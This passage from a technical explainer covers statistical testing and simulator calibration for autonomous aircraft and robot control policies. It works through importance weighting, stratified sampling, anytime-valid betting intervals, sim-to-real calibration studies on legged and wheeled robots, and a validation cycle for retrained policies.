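where ξᵢ is 1 if they collected the result and 0 if not. Since ξᵢ/πᵢ equals 1 on average, the correction is right on average whatever the probabilities are, as long as none is zero. In the aircraft team's log of 10,000 simulated runs, 15 live runs represent about 1,000 near-stall starts and nine represent about 6,000 in level pursuit. Each near-stall difference therefore stands for 67 starts, and each level-pursuit difference for 667.

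The best probabilities for choosing live runs are proportional to the expected size of the simulator's error, √E[(y − f)²], times the consequence weight if the team wants the expected loss. This slightly changes the earlier advice, because a group with unpredictable outcomes needs many live runs when the team uses live results alone, but fewer if the simulator can predict which runs will fail. The team has to guess these errors beforehand, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that poor guesses and extreme probabilities can produce very noisy estimates. Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing their rule with a uniform one.

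Their method decides separately whether to run each case live, so the number of live runs varies. A team expecting 40 could easily end up with 30 or 50. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) fixes the total while still selecting cases with unequal probabilities, and proves that in large samples the estimate's variance is no higher than with separate decisions and may be much lower.

Estimating the correction separately in each group is simpler and suits the weighted plan. The team draws starts at random within each group, averages the live-minus-simulated differences there, and then combines these averages, weighting each by its group's share. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found in simulations that this helps when the prediction errors differ between groups in average or spread, and makes little difference otherwise. In two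 applications in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), grouping reduced variance by about 20% compared with simple random sampling, while adjusting the number of cases per group gave almost no further reduction.

Neither approach works for test points picked by hand. Suppose a test pilot chooses the 15 near-stall starts and, hoping to find failures, takes 12 from the harder half. The expected success rate is 0.55, although the true rate for the group is 0.70. The team can't correct this with weights, since no one knows how likely the pilot was to choose each start. It could fit a model of how difficulty affects success, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on the model's. Runs chosen by hand are still useful for finding faults, and the team should report them separately, like the reserve runs and the common-matrix runs.

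Some starts may have no chance of being selected for a live run because the team cannot stage them. If these starts account for 2% of use and the estimated success rate for the rest is 0.815, the overall success rate lies between 0.80 (if the policy would fail from all the unstaged starts) and 0.82 (if it would succeed from all of them), before allowing for sampling error.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

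A campaign may end early because the aircraft is damaged, the money runs out, or the results already look convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated for a number of runs fixed in advance. If the team checks a 95% interval at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it excludes a particular value, the chance of excluding that value when it is true rises from 5% to about 14%.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe an interval that remains valid however often the team looks. The method, published in June, tests every possible value m of the true average by betting against it. Each test starts with a wealth of 1. Before each live run, the method chooses a stake λ, and afterwards it multiplies the wealth by

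1 + λ(y − m).

If m is the true average, the bets are fair, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval contains every value of m for which the wealth has never reached 20.

Simulated results determine the stakes. The team supplies a set of simulators, each described only by the average and variance of its scores. The method combines them into an overall average a and variance v, giving more weight to those that have predicted the live results well so far, and in its standard form sets

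λ = (a − m)/[v + (a − m)²],

with a limit that keeps the wealth above zero. Suppose the simulators predict a success rate of 0.88, with a variance of 0.106, and the method is testing m = 0.5. The stake is 1.52, so a success multiplies the wealth by 1.76 and a failure by 0.24. After six straight successes the wealth is almost 30, and the interval no longer includes 0.5. If the simulators had predicted 0.2, the method would have bet the wrong way and lost wealth, so 0.5 would have stayed in the interval for longer. Bad simulators make the interval wider but not invalid.

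An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), used simulator-guided bets to improve a single estimate, without an interval. In August, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gave a full account of the new method and tested it on data from a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. Compared with other methods that guarantee coverage, the method made intervals about 10% narrower with up to 10 runs, 32% with up to 30 and 37% with up to 50.

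The method doesn't need paired runs, so a team can use it even if it can't reproduce its live starts in simulation. But it can't use simulated results to tell which live runs are hard. For two of the three robots, the "simulators" were artificial score distributions that did not model the robot. Part of the gain therefore comes from a sensible betting strategy, and narrower intervals are not evidence that a simulator is realistic.

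The guarantee assumes that live runs are independent draws with the same average. Updating the policy between flights, as engineers did in Have Remy, would break this assumption. So would the aircraft team's targeted runs, unless the team adjusts the scores. Hait, who studies comparisons between two AI systems, gives an adjustment that also works for a single policy. If the team picks group i with probability πᵢ and the group's share of use is pᵢ, it multiplies each score from that group by pᵢ/πᵢ, as in importance sampling. The team can then rescale the adjusted scores to between 0 and 1 and bet on them.

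This adjustment is costly by itself. If the team chose the group at random before each run, with the weighted plan's proportions as probabilities, 40 runs would give a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.075. A success in level pursuit would count as 2.67 and one near the stall as only 0.27, so the estimate would depend heavily on how often each group happened to come up. The team can avoid this by starting from the simulated average and adjusting only the differences:

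0.88 + (pᵢ/πᵢ)(y − fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the group's simulated success rate. The standard error falls back to about 0.075, even though these simulated rates are up to 17 points too high. Here the simulator is valuable without distinguishing between runs in the same group.

### When results guide the choice of runs

*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) warns that letting earlier results determine later runs can bias a plain average. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time at some test point. The team flies two runs there, moves on if both succeed, and otherwise flies two more. The success rate it reports will average 0.56, because the team stops after two successes but adds more runs after any worse start, which tends to pull a low rate back up.

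To avoid this, the team must set and record the selection probabilities before each run, using only earlier results. The prediction f can come from the surrogate model, refitted after every flight, as long as the team saves each prediction before seeing the outcome. Errors in the surrogate then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

The scoring rules that pick the next live run don't meet this requirement, because they always choose the highest-scoring candidate and so give every other candidate a probability of 0. The team could instead draw half of its runs at random from the operational profile and use the scoring rule to choose the rest. No result would then have a weight above 2, by the same 1/ε limit as in importance sampling.

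If the team wants an interval only for the overall average, it can pool all the adjusted scores. If the accrediting authority wants an interval for each group, or the groups' shares may change later, each group needs its own interval that stays valid at any stopping time. Combining these into an interval for the average gives a wider result than pooling. In Hait's simplest case, with five equal groups, it is at least 2.2 times as wide.

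If a team has flown 20 runs under the weighted plan and 20 more from the highest-scoring starts, it can still get a valid estimate from the first 20, provided it drew those starts at random within each group. The standard error would be about 0.11, compared with 0.075 if all 40 runs had followed the weighted plan. The later runs can't improve the estimate without further assumptions, but they can reveal errors in the simulator.

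## Correcting the simulator where the policy goes, and testing again

In the aircraft example, the real aircraft lost more height than the simulator predicted in 13 of the 15 near-stall runs. The team can report this error and leave the simulator alone, or it can calibrate the simulator, which means adjusting it to match the flight logs more closely. As long as the policy stays frozen, calibration changes the predictions but not the live evidence, because the 40 results still apply to the same policy on the same aircraft. Retraining the policy in the corrected simulator is a bigger step, because the new policy may go to states where nobody has flown.

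### What the team can change

The simplest correction changes the simulator's physical parameters, such as the aircraft's mass, its drag or the delay in its control surfaces. Engineers have only a few numbers to fit and can check some of them independently, for instance by weighing the aircraft. But changing parameters cannot add an effect that the equations leave out, such as a wing dropping suddenly at the stall.

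A second option is to learn a correction to the policy's actions. A small neural network takes the recent motion as input and adds an amount Δ to each command before it reaches the simulated aircraft, so the next state becomes f(s, a + Δ(s)) instead of f(s, a). If the real elevator moves less than commanded at high speed, the network can shrink the simulated command to match. The real aircraft still receives the policy's original commands.

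The network can instead add a force or torque directly to the simulated physics. This can represent more kinds of error, including friction and missing lift, and it can act at every physics step instead of only when the policy issues a command. However, the network can also learn forces that do not exist in reality.

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, compared all three on a simulated four-legged robot. They treated an altered simulator as the real world, corrected the original simulator to match it, and retrained the walking policy. In one test, the altered simulator had six different values for joint friction and rotor inertia. Fitting those six values gave a policy about as good as one retrained in the altered simulator, while the neural networks at best made no difference. In the other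 test, the altered simulator had a spring on one leg. Fitting friction and inertia then produced policies far worse than the original policy, while both kinds of network helped. A team should therefore try fitting parameters first, and add a network only if it clearly improves predictions of runs left out of the fit.

### Aiming the fit

Correcting the simulator means minimising some measure of its error, and the choice of data and weights determines where it improves. Using the policy's own live runs focuses the fit on the states the policy visits. However, the weighted plan put extra runs in the dangerous groups, so the team has to decide how much each run should count. It can restore normal frequencies by weighting each run by pᵢ/nᵢ, the group's share of use divided by its number of live runs, or use pᵢwᵢ/nᵢ to account for consequences as well.

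With frequency weights, a near-stall run has a weight of 0.10/15 = 0.0067 and a level-pursuit run has a weight of 0.60/9 = 0.067, ten times as much. The fit would mostly improve level flight, where the simulator is already good. With consequence weights, the near-stall run has a weight of 0.033, half that of the level-pursuit run. The team could compute squared errors over half-second windows, average them within each run, and apply these weights to the averages.

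Cao and colleagues learn the weights instead. Their method alternates between raising the weights where prediction errors are largest and refitting the simulator to the reweighted data. They aim to prevent small errors from reversing a policy's ranking of its actions. On their largest supply-chain data set, the simulator's overall accuracy was 93.52%, compared with 93.51% for an earlier method, so weighting large errors more heavily did not lower the average. With 40 flights, though, the largest error may come from one gust or a faulty sensor, and a method that keeps raising that error's weight would fit the simulator to the gust or the fault.

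### Matching distributions on a walking robot

Dao and Fern also corrected a simulator with data from a real robot. As in the aircraft replays, a simulated and a real run soon drift apart unless the team regularly resets the simulator to the recorded state. Resetting requires measuring the position and speed of the robot's body, usually with motion-capture cameras, so Dao and Fern compared only how often each joint position, joint velocity and policy action occurred in simulation and on the real robot.

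Their measure is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values in one sample must move to turn it into the other. For samples of equal size, this is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. Suppose a real knee joint passes through 0°, 10°, 20° and 10°, and the simulated knee makes the same movement one step earlier, at 10°, 20°, 10° and 0°. The simulated angle is off by 10° at every step, but both samples contain the same values when sorted (0°, 10°, 10° and 20°), so the distance is zero. If the simulated knee reached 24° instead of 20°, the distance would be (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1°.

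The procedure had the following steps:

1. Train a policy in the original simulator and run it on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, 64 times for four seconds each (256 seconds in all), with random commands for speed and direction.
2. Run the same policy with the same commands in the simulator.
3. Rescale the joint positions, joint velocities and actions to a common range, compute the distance for each joint, average over the joints, and add the averages for the three kinds of data.
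4. Adjust a small network for each joint, which adds a torque in the simulator, and repeat the simulated runs until the total distance stops falling. A search algorithm proposes the adjustments, so nobody needs the simulator's derivatives.
5. Retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and test it on the robot.

In the harder of two experiments, the robot walked on its hind legs. Dao and Fern gave each policy a constant command for four seconds and measured by hand, to about 5 centimetres, how far the robot ended up from where it should have been. Combining their forward and sideways errors gives these distances:

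| Command | Error before (m) | Error after (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Backwards | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Sideways, positive direction | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Sideways, negative direction | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Turning, positive direction | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Turning, negative direction | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The average fell from 0.49 to 0.14 metres, although one direction of turning got worse. In the other experiment, the robot walked on all four legs with a spring tied to one of them. The original policy drifted by up to about 2 metres and failed completely in one sideways direction. The retrained policy followed every command, with errors of about half a metre or less.

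These are large improvements from little data, but they reflect the whole procedure, not only the simulator correction. Dao and Fern didn't give a policy the same extra training in the uncorrected simulator, so some of the gain could come from longer training. They also reported only one figure per command, with no measure of scatter. They didn't compare the drift that the corrected simulator predicted for the new policy with the drift that occurred, which is the comparison a tester would need.

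Ignoring time made the fit more robust in simulation. When Dao and Fern added strong random torques and shifted the logs by up to a tenth of a second, the fitted friction and inertia values were off by 19% on average. Moment-by-moment matching was off by 86% with the same joint data, and by 38% even with the body's full position and speed.

For aircraft, comparing each variable separately can miss errors in how the variables occur together. A simulator could produce low airspeeds and steep banks each as often as the real aircraft does, but never both at once, and the distance would still be zero. Dao and Fern argue that a robot's body and controller largely fix how its joints move together. The aircraft team has less reason to assume this, so it should add variables that combine the dangerous factors, such as the margin above the stall speed at the current load. It should also compute the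 distance separately for each state group, because otherwise a few seconds near the stall will hardly affect it.

The procedure failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever the policy tried to walk backwards. The data contained no successful backward steps, and the fit found no correction that reproduced the falls. Dao and Fern say that adding the falls to the data would not have solved this, because a robot can fall in many ways and the search can match falls by making the simulated robot fail for an arbitrary reason. The aircraft team has a similar problem if most near-stall runs end at a safety limit. It needs logs of the seconds before control was lost, and some runs in which the policy recovered.

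### Fitting to the value of one policy

Matching the motion is not the only possible aim. Zeng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Difference Calibration of Black-Box Simulators*, published in October, fit the simulator so that it gives the right value, the expected future return, for one fixed policy. The method needs only single recorded steps from the real system. For a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

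δ = r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s),

where both values come from simulated runs that start in those states. If simulated and real rewards follow the same formula, δ is on average γ times the value-weighted error from the formula for the performance gap. The method therefore corrects the errors that change the return and can ignore the rest.

After each step, it changes every parameter by the product of a small step size, δ, and the slope of V_sim(s), which is how much the value rises per unit increase in that parameter. Suppose the current state has a simulated value of 60, the step earns 0.8, the recorded next state has a value of 58, and γ is 0.99. Then δ = 0.8 + 0.99 × 58 − 60 = −1.78, so the real system did worse than expected. If raising the drag by 1% lowers the current state's value by 0.5, the product of δ and the slope is −1.78 × −0.5 = 0.89, and a step size of 0.1 raises the drag by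 0.089%. The team can estimate the slope by repeating the simulated runs with slightly different parameters.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method finds the right parameters if some setting makes the policy's simulated value match its true value in every state the policy reaches. If no setting does, the error in the value stays within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Cutting the error tenfold takes a little over 100 times as many simulated runs when such a setting exists. Otherwise it takes about 1,000 times as many with two of their three variants, and 10,000 times with the third.

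The work is mathematical and involves no robot or other hardware. It assumes that recorded steps occur as often as they do under the policy, so the aircraft team would have to reweight its targeted runs. Correlation between neighbouring steps from one flight can also make the calculated standard error too small. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, where the simulator cannot match the value, a correlation of 0.9 makes the calculated error less than a quarter of what it should be.

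*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* goes further and adjusts the simulator so that the policy trained in it performs as well as possible in reality, whether or not the simulator predicts well. Many simulators can lead to equally good policies, so the paper suggests choosing the most accurate of them. The method has been tried only in simple simulated examples. It could be useful for training, but a simulator chosen for the policies it produces should not be used to predict live results unless its predictions are checked separately.

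### Correcting physics and leftover errors together

The method in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2025), by contrast, has been tested on hardware. It separates simulator error caused by wrong physical parameters from the error that remains once those are right, which includes mistakes in the robot's map of the ground. Yu and Liu trained a network on a million short simulated recordings with known parameters and errors. Given two seconds of real driving, the network outputs a range of plausible corrections instead of a single best one, and the policy then trains in simulators with corrections drawn from that range.

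The robot was a Jackal, a small four-wheeled vehicle, with a broken front-left axle. It had to drive a figure-eight course on indoor floors and on outdoor ground with snow, mud and wet grass. All the methods succeeded in every indoor run. Outdoors, each had 27 runs:

| Method | Successes outdoors |
|---|---|
| Policy trained further on real data only | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Physical parameters corrected | 14 of 27 (52%) |
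| Parameters and leftover errors corrected | 19 of 27 (70%) |

The gain from 7 to 19 is too large to attribute to chance. The gain from 14 to 19, which is the evidence for correcting the leftover errors, could easily be chance, though removing that correction lowered the return in all ten simulated settings. The fitted parameters also made physical sense, since the damping of the front-left wheel came out near zero, as expected for a wheel the motor no longer turns.

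Yu and Liu designed the method for a robot that adapts during a mission. The method updates the policy whenever a detector finds abnormal motion, and the robot doesn't regain its earlier behaviour when it returns to normal ground. Two runs an hour apart may therefore test different policies. A test team could instead freeze the policy and apply the same calibration to its logs after the flights.

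### Exploratory runs to identify the physics

The methods so far mostly collect live data while the policy does its task, but a robot can also choose actions because they reveal the unknown parameters. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) trains an exploration policy in the simulator, runs it once on the real robot, fits the parameters, and then trains the policy for the actual task. For example, a robot must know a ball's mass to hit the ball to a target, but it can learn the mass by hitting the ball in any direction.

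The exploration policy looks for motions with high Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the recorded motion. If J is the change in the next state per unit change in each parameter, and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

F = (1/σ²) Σ JᵀJ,

summed over the steps of the run. For an unbiased estimate, the variances of the fitted parameters add up to at least the trace of F⁻¹, so Memmel and colleagues choose the policy that makes this trace small.

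On a real robot arm, the method balanced a rod with an unknown weight distribution in six of nine attempts. A policy trained on a wide range of simulated rods, without any real data, never succeeded. In a shuffleboard task, the method scored 7 of 10 and the simulation-only policy scored 3 of 10, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. These comparisons show that real data helps, but not that exploratory data helps more than data from ordinary runs, because no real-robot comparison used ordinary runs.

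Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, made that comparison in October. They fitted 60 parameters of a real humanoid robot, the Booster K1, and measured prediction error on runs they had not used in the fit. Data from ordinary walking commands reduced the error by 11.9%, commands chosen with ASID's criterion by 10.0%, and their own method by 14.4%. Ordinary runs were therefore enough to get most of the improvement, and Shin and colleagues report that the lower error has so far done little to improve control of the robot. In a simulated test with a four-legged robot, retraining after calibration cut the rate of falls from 22.4% to 2.6% with ordinary data and to 0.7% with data from their method.

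Their way of collecting data would suit the aircraft team. For safety, they keep the existing policy in control and choose only the commands it receives. The team could similarly make the artificial vehicle in the camera image speed up, stop and turn so that the policy flies informative manoeuvres. These runs should come from the reserve, since their success rate doesn't measure how well the policy performs in normal use. Exploratory data also can't supply physics that the simulator lacks. *ASBI* (2025), which chooses a robot's actions in rounds as it learns, explicitly assumes that the simulator and reality follow the same equations.

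### When two wrong parameters cancel

Shin and colleagues' main reason for designing special runs is that ordinary data can fit well with the wrong parameters. In their simplest example, an input u pushes an object and damping slows it:

next position = position + a × u − b × speed + noise.

If the fitted damping b is wrong, the fitted a is wrong on average by

(error in b) × Σ(u × speed)/Σu².

Suppose the true values are a = 1.0 and b = 0.2, and in every recorded step the speed is twice the input. The object then moves by 1.0u − 0.2 × 2u = 0.6u. A simulator with a = 1.4 and b = 0.4 also gives 1.4u − 0.4 × 2u = 0.6u, so no amount of such data can distinguish its values from the true ones. If the input later drops to zero while the object is still moving, this simulator applies twice the correct damping.

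Shin and colleagues tested this by fitting the model to two recordings, one with a steady push and one that alternated between strong and weak pushes. Each fit matched its own recording to nearly the noise level, but only the fit to the alternating recording recovered the right parameters and predicted a new run well.

Thrust and drag errors could cancel in this way on the aircraft. If both forces are 10% too high in the simulator, the simulated aircraft still holds its speed in level pursuit, but it slows down about 10% too quickly when the policy closes the throttle. This does little harm while the policy keeps the throttle open, but a retrained policy that often closes it would expose the error. Temporal-difference calibration permits such cancellation by design, because it treats a simulator as correct if it gives the right value, even if the motion is wrong.

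Learned corrections can fail less predictably outside the data. Dao and Fern found that networks fitted to one step at a time could make the simulator worse. Over a longer run, small errors carried the robot into unfamiliar states, where the networks produced unsuitable corrections. The team should therefore fit over longer windows, such as half a second, and make the correction fade to zero away from the recorded states. The uncorrected physics may also be wrong there, but engineers know what it contains.

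### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Success rates from live runs apply only to the policy that was tested. If eight of 15 near-stall runs succeeded, that rate doesn't estimate how often a retrained policy will succeed if it reacts differently near the stall. The recorded motion is still useful after retraining because it shows what the aircraft does next from a given state and action. It remains valid for any policy that takes similar actions in similar states, unless the aircraft has changed.

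In a supply-chain study, *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, forecasting models trained on simulated data from the new policy predicted real outcomes better than identical models trained on real data from the old one, even though the simulator had measurable errors. *Ready from Day 1* (2026) used early observations from the new policy to adjust models trained on old-policy data, and found limited benefit. Although aircraft differ from warehouses, the same reasoning applies, so a large set of real results from an old policy can be less useful than an imperfect simulation of the policy that will fly.

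Retraining can also lead the policy toward the remaining mistakes. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" in policies that keep learning after simulation. When training overestimates the value of an action in a state poorly covered by the data, the next policy takes that action more often and reaches states with even less coverage.

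The team can check how far the visited states have moved before it flies the new policy. It simulates 10,000 runs in the corrected simulator, sorts them into the same groups, and compares each group's share with its earlier share.

| State group | Old policy | New policy | Live runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level pursuit | 0.60 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Hard turns | 0.25 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Near stall | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15 |
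| Negative-g descent | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7 |
| Target lost | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Steep dive | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.14, so 14% of runs have moved to a different group. Of these, the 6% that moved to level pursuit are little cause for concern. The 8% in steep dives matter much more, because the team has no live runs there. If a failure in a dive has a consequence weight of 5, the expected loss from dives alone could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40 per run, a range wider than the 0.36 that the simulator originally predicted for all groups together. (If some reserve runs included steep dives, they would tell the team about the aircraft's motion there, but not about the new policy's success.)

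The shares don't change when states move within a group. A more sensitive check is to train a classifier to tell old runs from new ones. If it can't do better than guessing on runs it has not seen, the states have probably not moved much. Yu and Liu's detector similarly compares a recent stretch of driving with a normal one, and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than 99% of the differences between normal stretches. The team should include the policy's actions in the comparison, because a new action in a familiar state can also reach an untested part of the simulator.

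### Holding back live runs

A simulator almost always matches the runs used to correct it better than new ones, so the team has to keep some runs out of the fit. Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 also requires this, and the same applies to a simulator tuned to raise the correlation between simulated and real scores. The team should hold back whole runs, preferably every run from a given starting condition. If it split the log by time step, the fit would include states a fiftieth of a second away from the ones the simulator was supposed to predict.

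For the aircraft, the team might fit the simulator to 26 runs and hold back 14: six near the stall, three in level pursuit, two each in hard turns and negative-g descent, and one with the target lost. If the team simply counts how often the corrected simulator predicts the height loss better than the old one, it needs at least six runs near the stall for a useful comparison. If the two simulators were equally accurate, one or the other would predict better on all six runs about 3% of the time, compared with about 6% for five runs. The other groups have too few held-out runs for separate conclusions.

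The held-out runs stop being a reliable test if the team uses them repeatedly to choose between corrections. Suppose it tries ten equally good corrections whose held-out errors vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 10%. The best will look about 15% better than the average. The team can instead choose using the 26 fitting runs, by dividing them into parts, fitting each correction to all but one part, and predicting the part left out, with each part left out in turn. It can then look at the 14 held-out runs only after making its choice.

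Calibration also affects the estimates that add live-minus-simulated differences to a simulated average. These differences are smaller in the runs used to fit the simulator than they would be in new runs. If the team includes the fitted runs, the estimate will be too close to the simulator's prediction and the interval will be too narrow. The team should calculate the differences from held-out or new runs.

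### The cycle and when to stop it

Ross and Bagnell's iterative method, which alternates between collecting data and refitting the model, provides the outline of a cycle. A test programme also needs fixed versions and separate runs for validation:

1. Before looking at the results, agree with the accrediting authority on the largest acceptable prediction error in each state group, and on the largest acceptable share of runs in groups without live evidence.
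2. Freeze the policy and the simulator, fly the planned live runs, and set some aside.
3. Fit the physical parameters to the remaining runs. Add a learned correction only if it predicts left-out runs clearly better.
4. Compare the old and corrected simulators on the runs set aside. If the corrected one is no better, keep the old one.
5. Simulate the frozen policy again in the chosen simulator, since its visited states and success rates may have changed.
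6. If the results call for a better policy, retrain it, freeze the new version, and check how far its visited states have moved.
7. Divide the next live runs according to the new shares, with extra runs for groups that have little or no live evidence. Earlier recordings can still help to fit the simulator, but only new runs count towards the new policy's success rate.

The team can stop when fresh runs meet both limits from the first step. These might be an average error of 5 metres in the height lost near the stall, and 2% of runs in untested groups. The second limit would rule out the retrained policy in the table until the team had flown it in steep dives. The error limit should apply to the upper end of a confidence interval, so that the team can't meet it with just two or three lucky runs.

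The cycle should stop if two successive corrections fail to reduce the error on fresh runs. The simulator then probably lacks some physical effect, and more flights of the same kind won't fix that. The team can build a better model of the effect, for instance with wind-tunnel data, or ask for accreditation that excludes the affected states.

Money may run out first, so the team should reserve the campaign's last runs from the start and fly them only with the final frozen policy. Updating the policy between batches of flights, as in Have Remy, leaves few live runs for each version. If the team divides 20 final runs as it did the original 40, and success rates are similar, the standard error would be about 0.11 for average success and 0.16 for expected loss. If the team then uses those runs to improve the simulator or the policy again, it needs new runs to validate the result.
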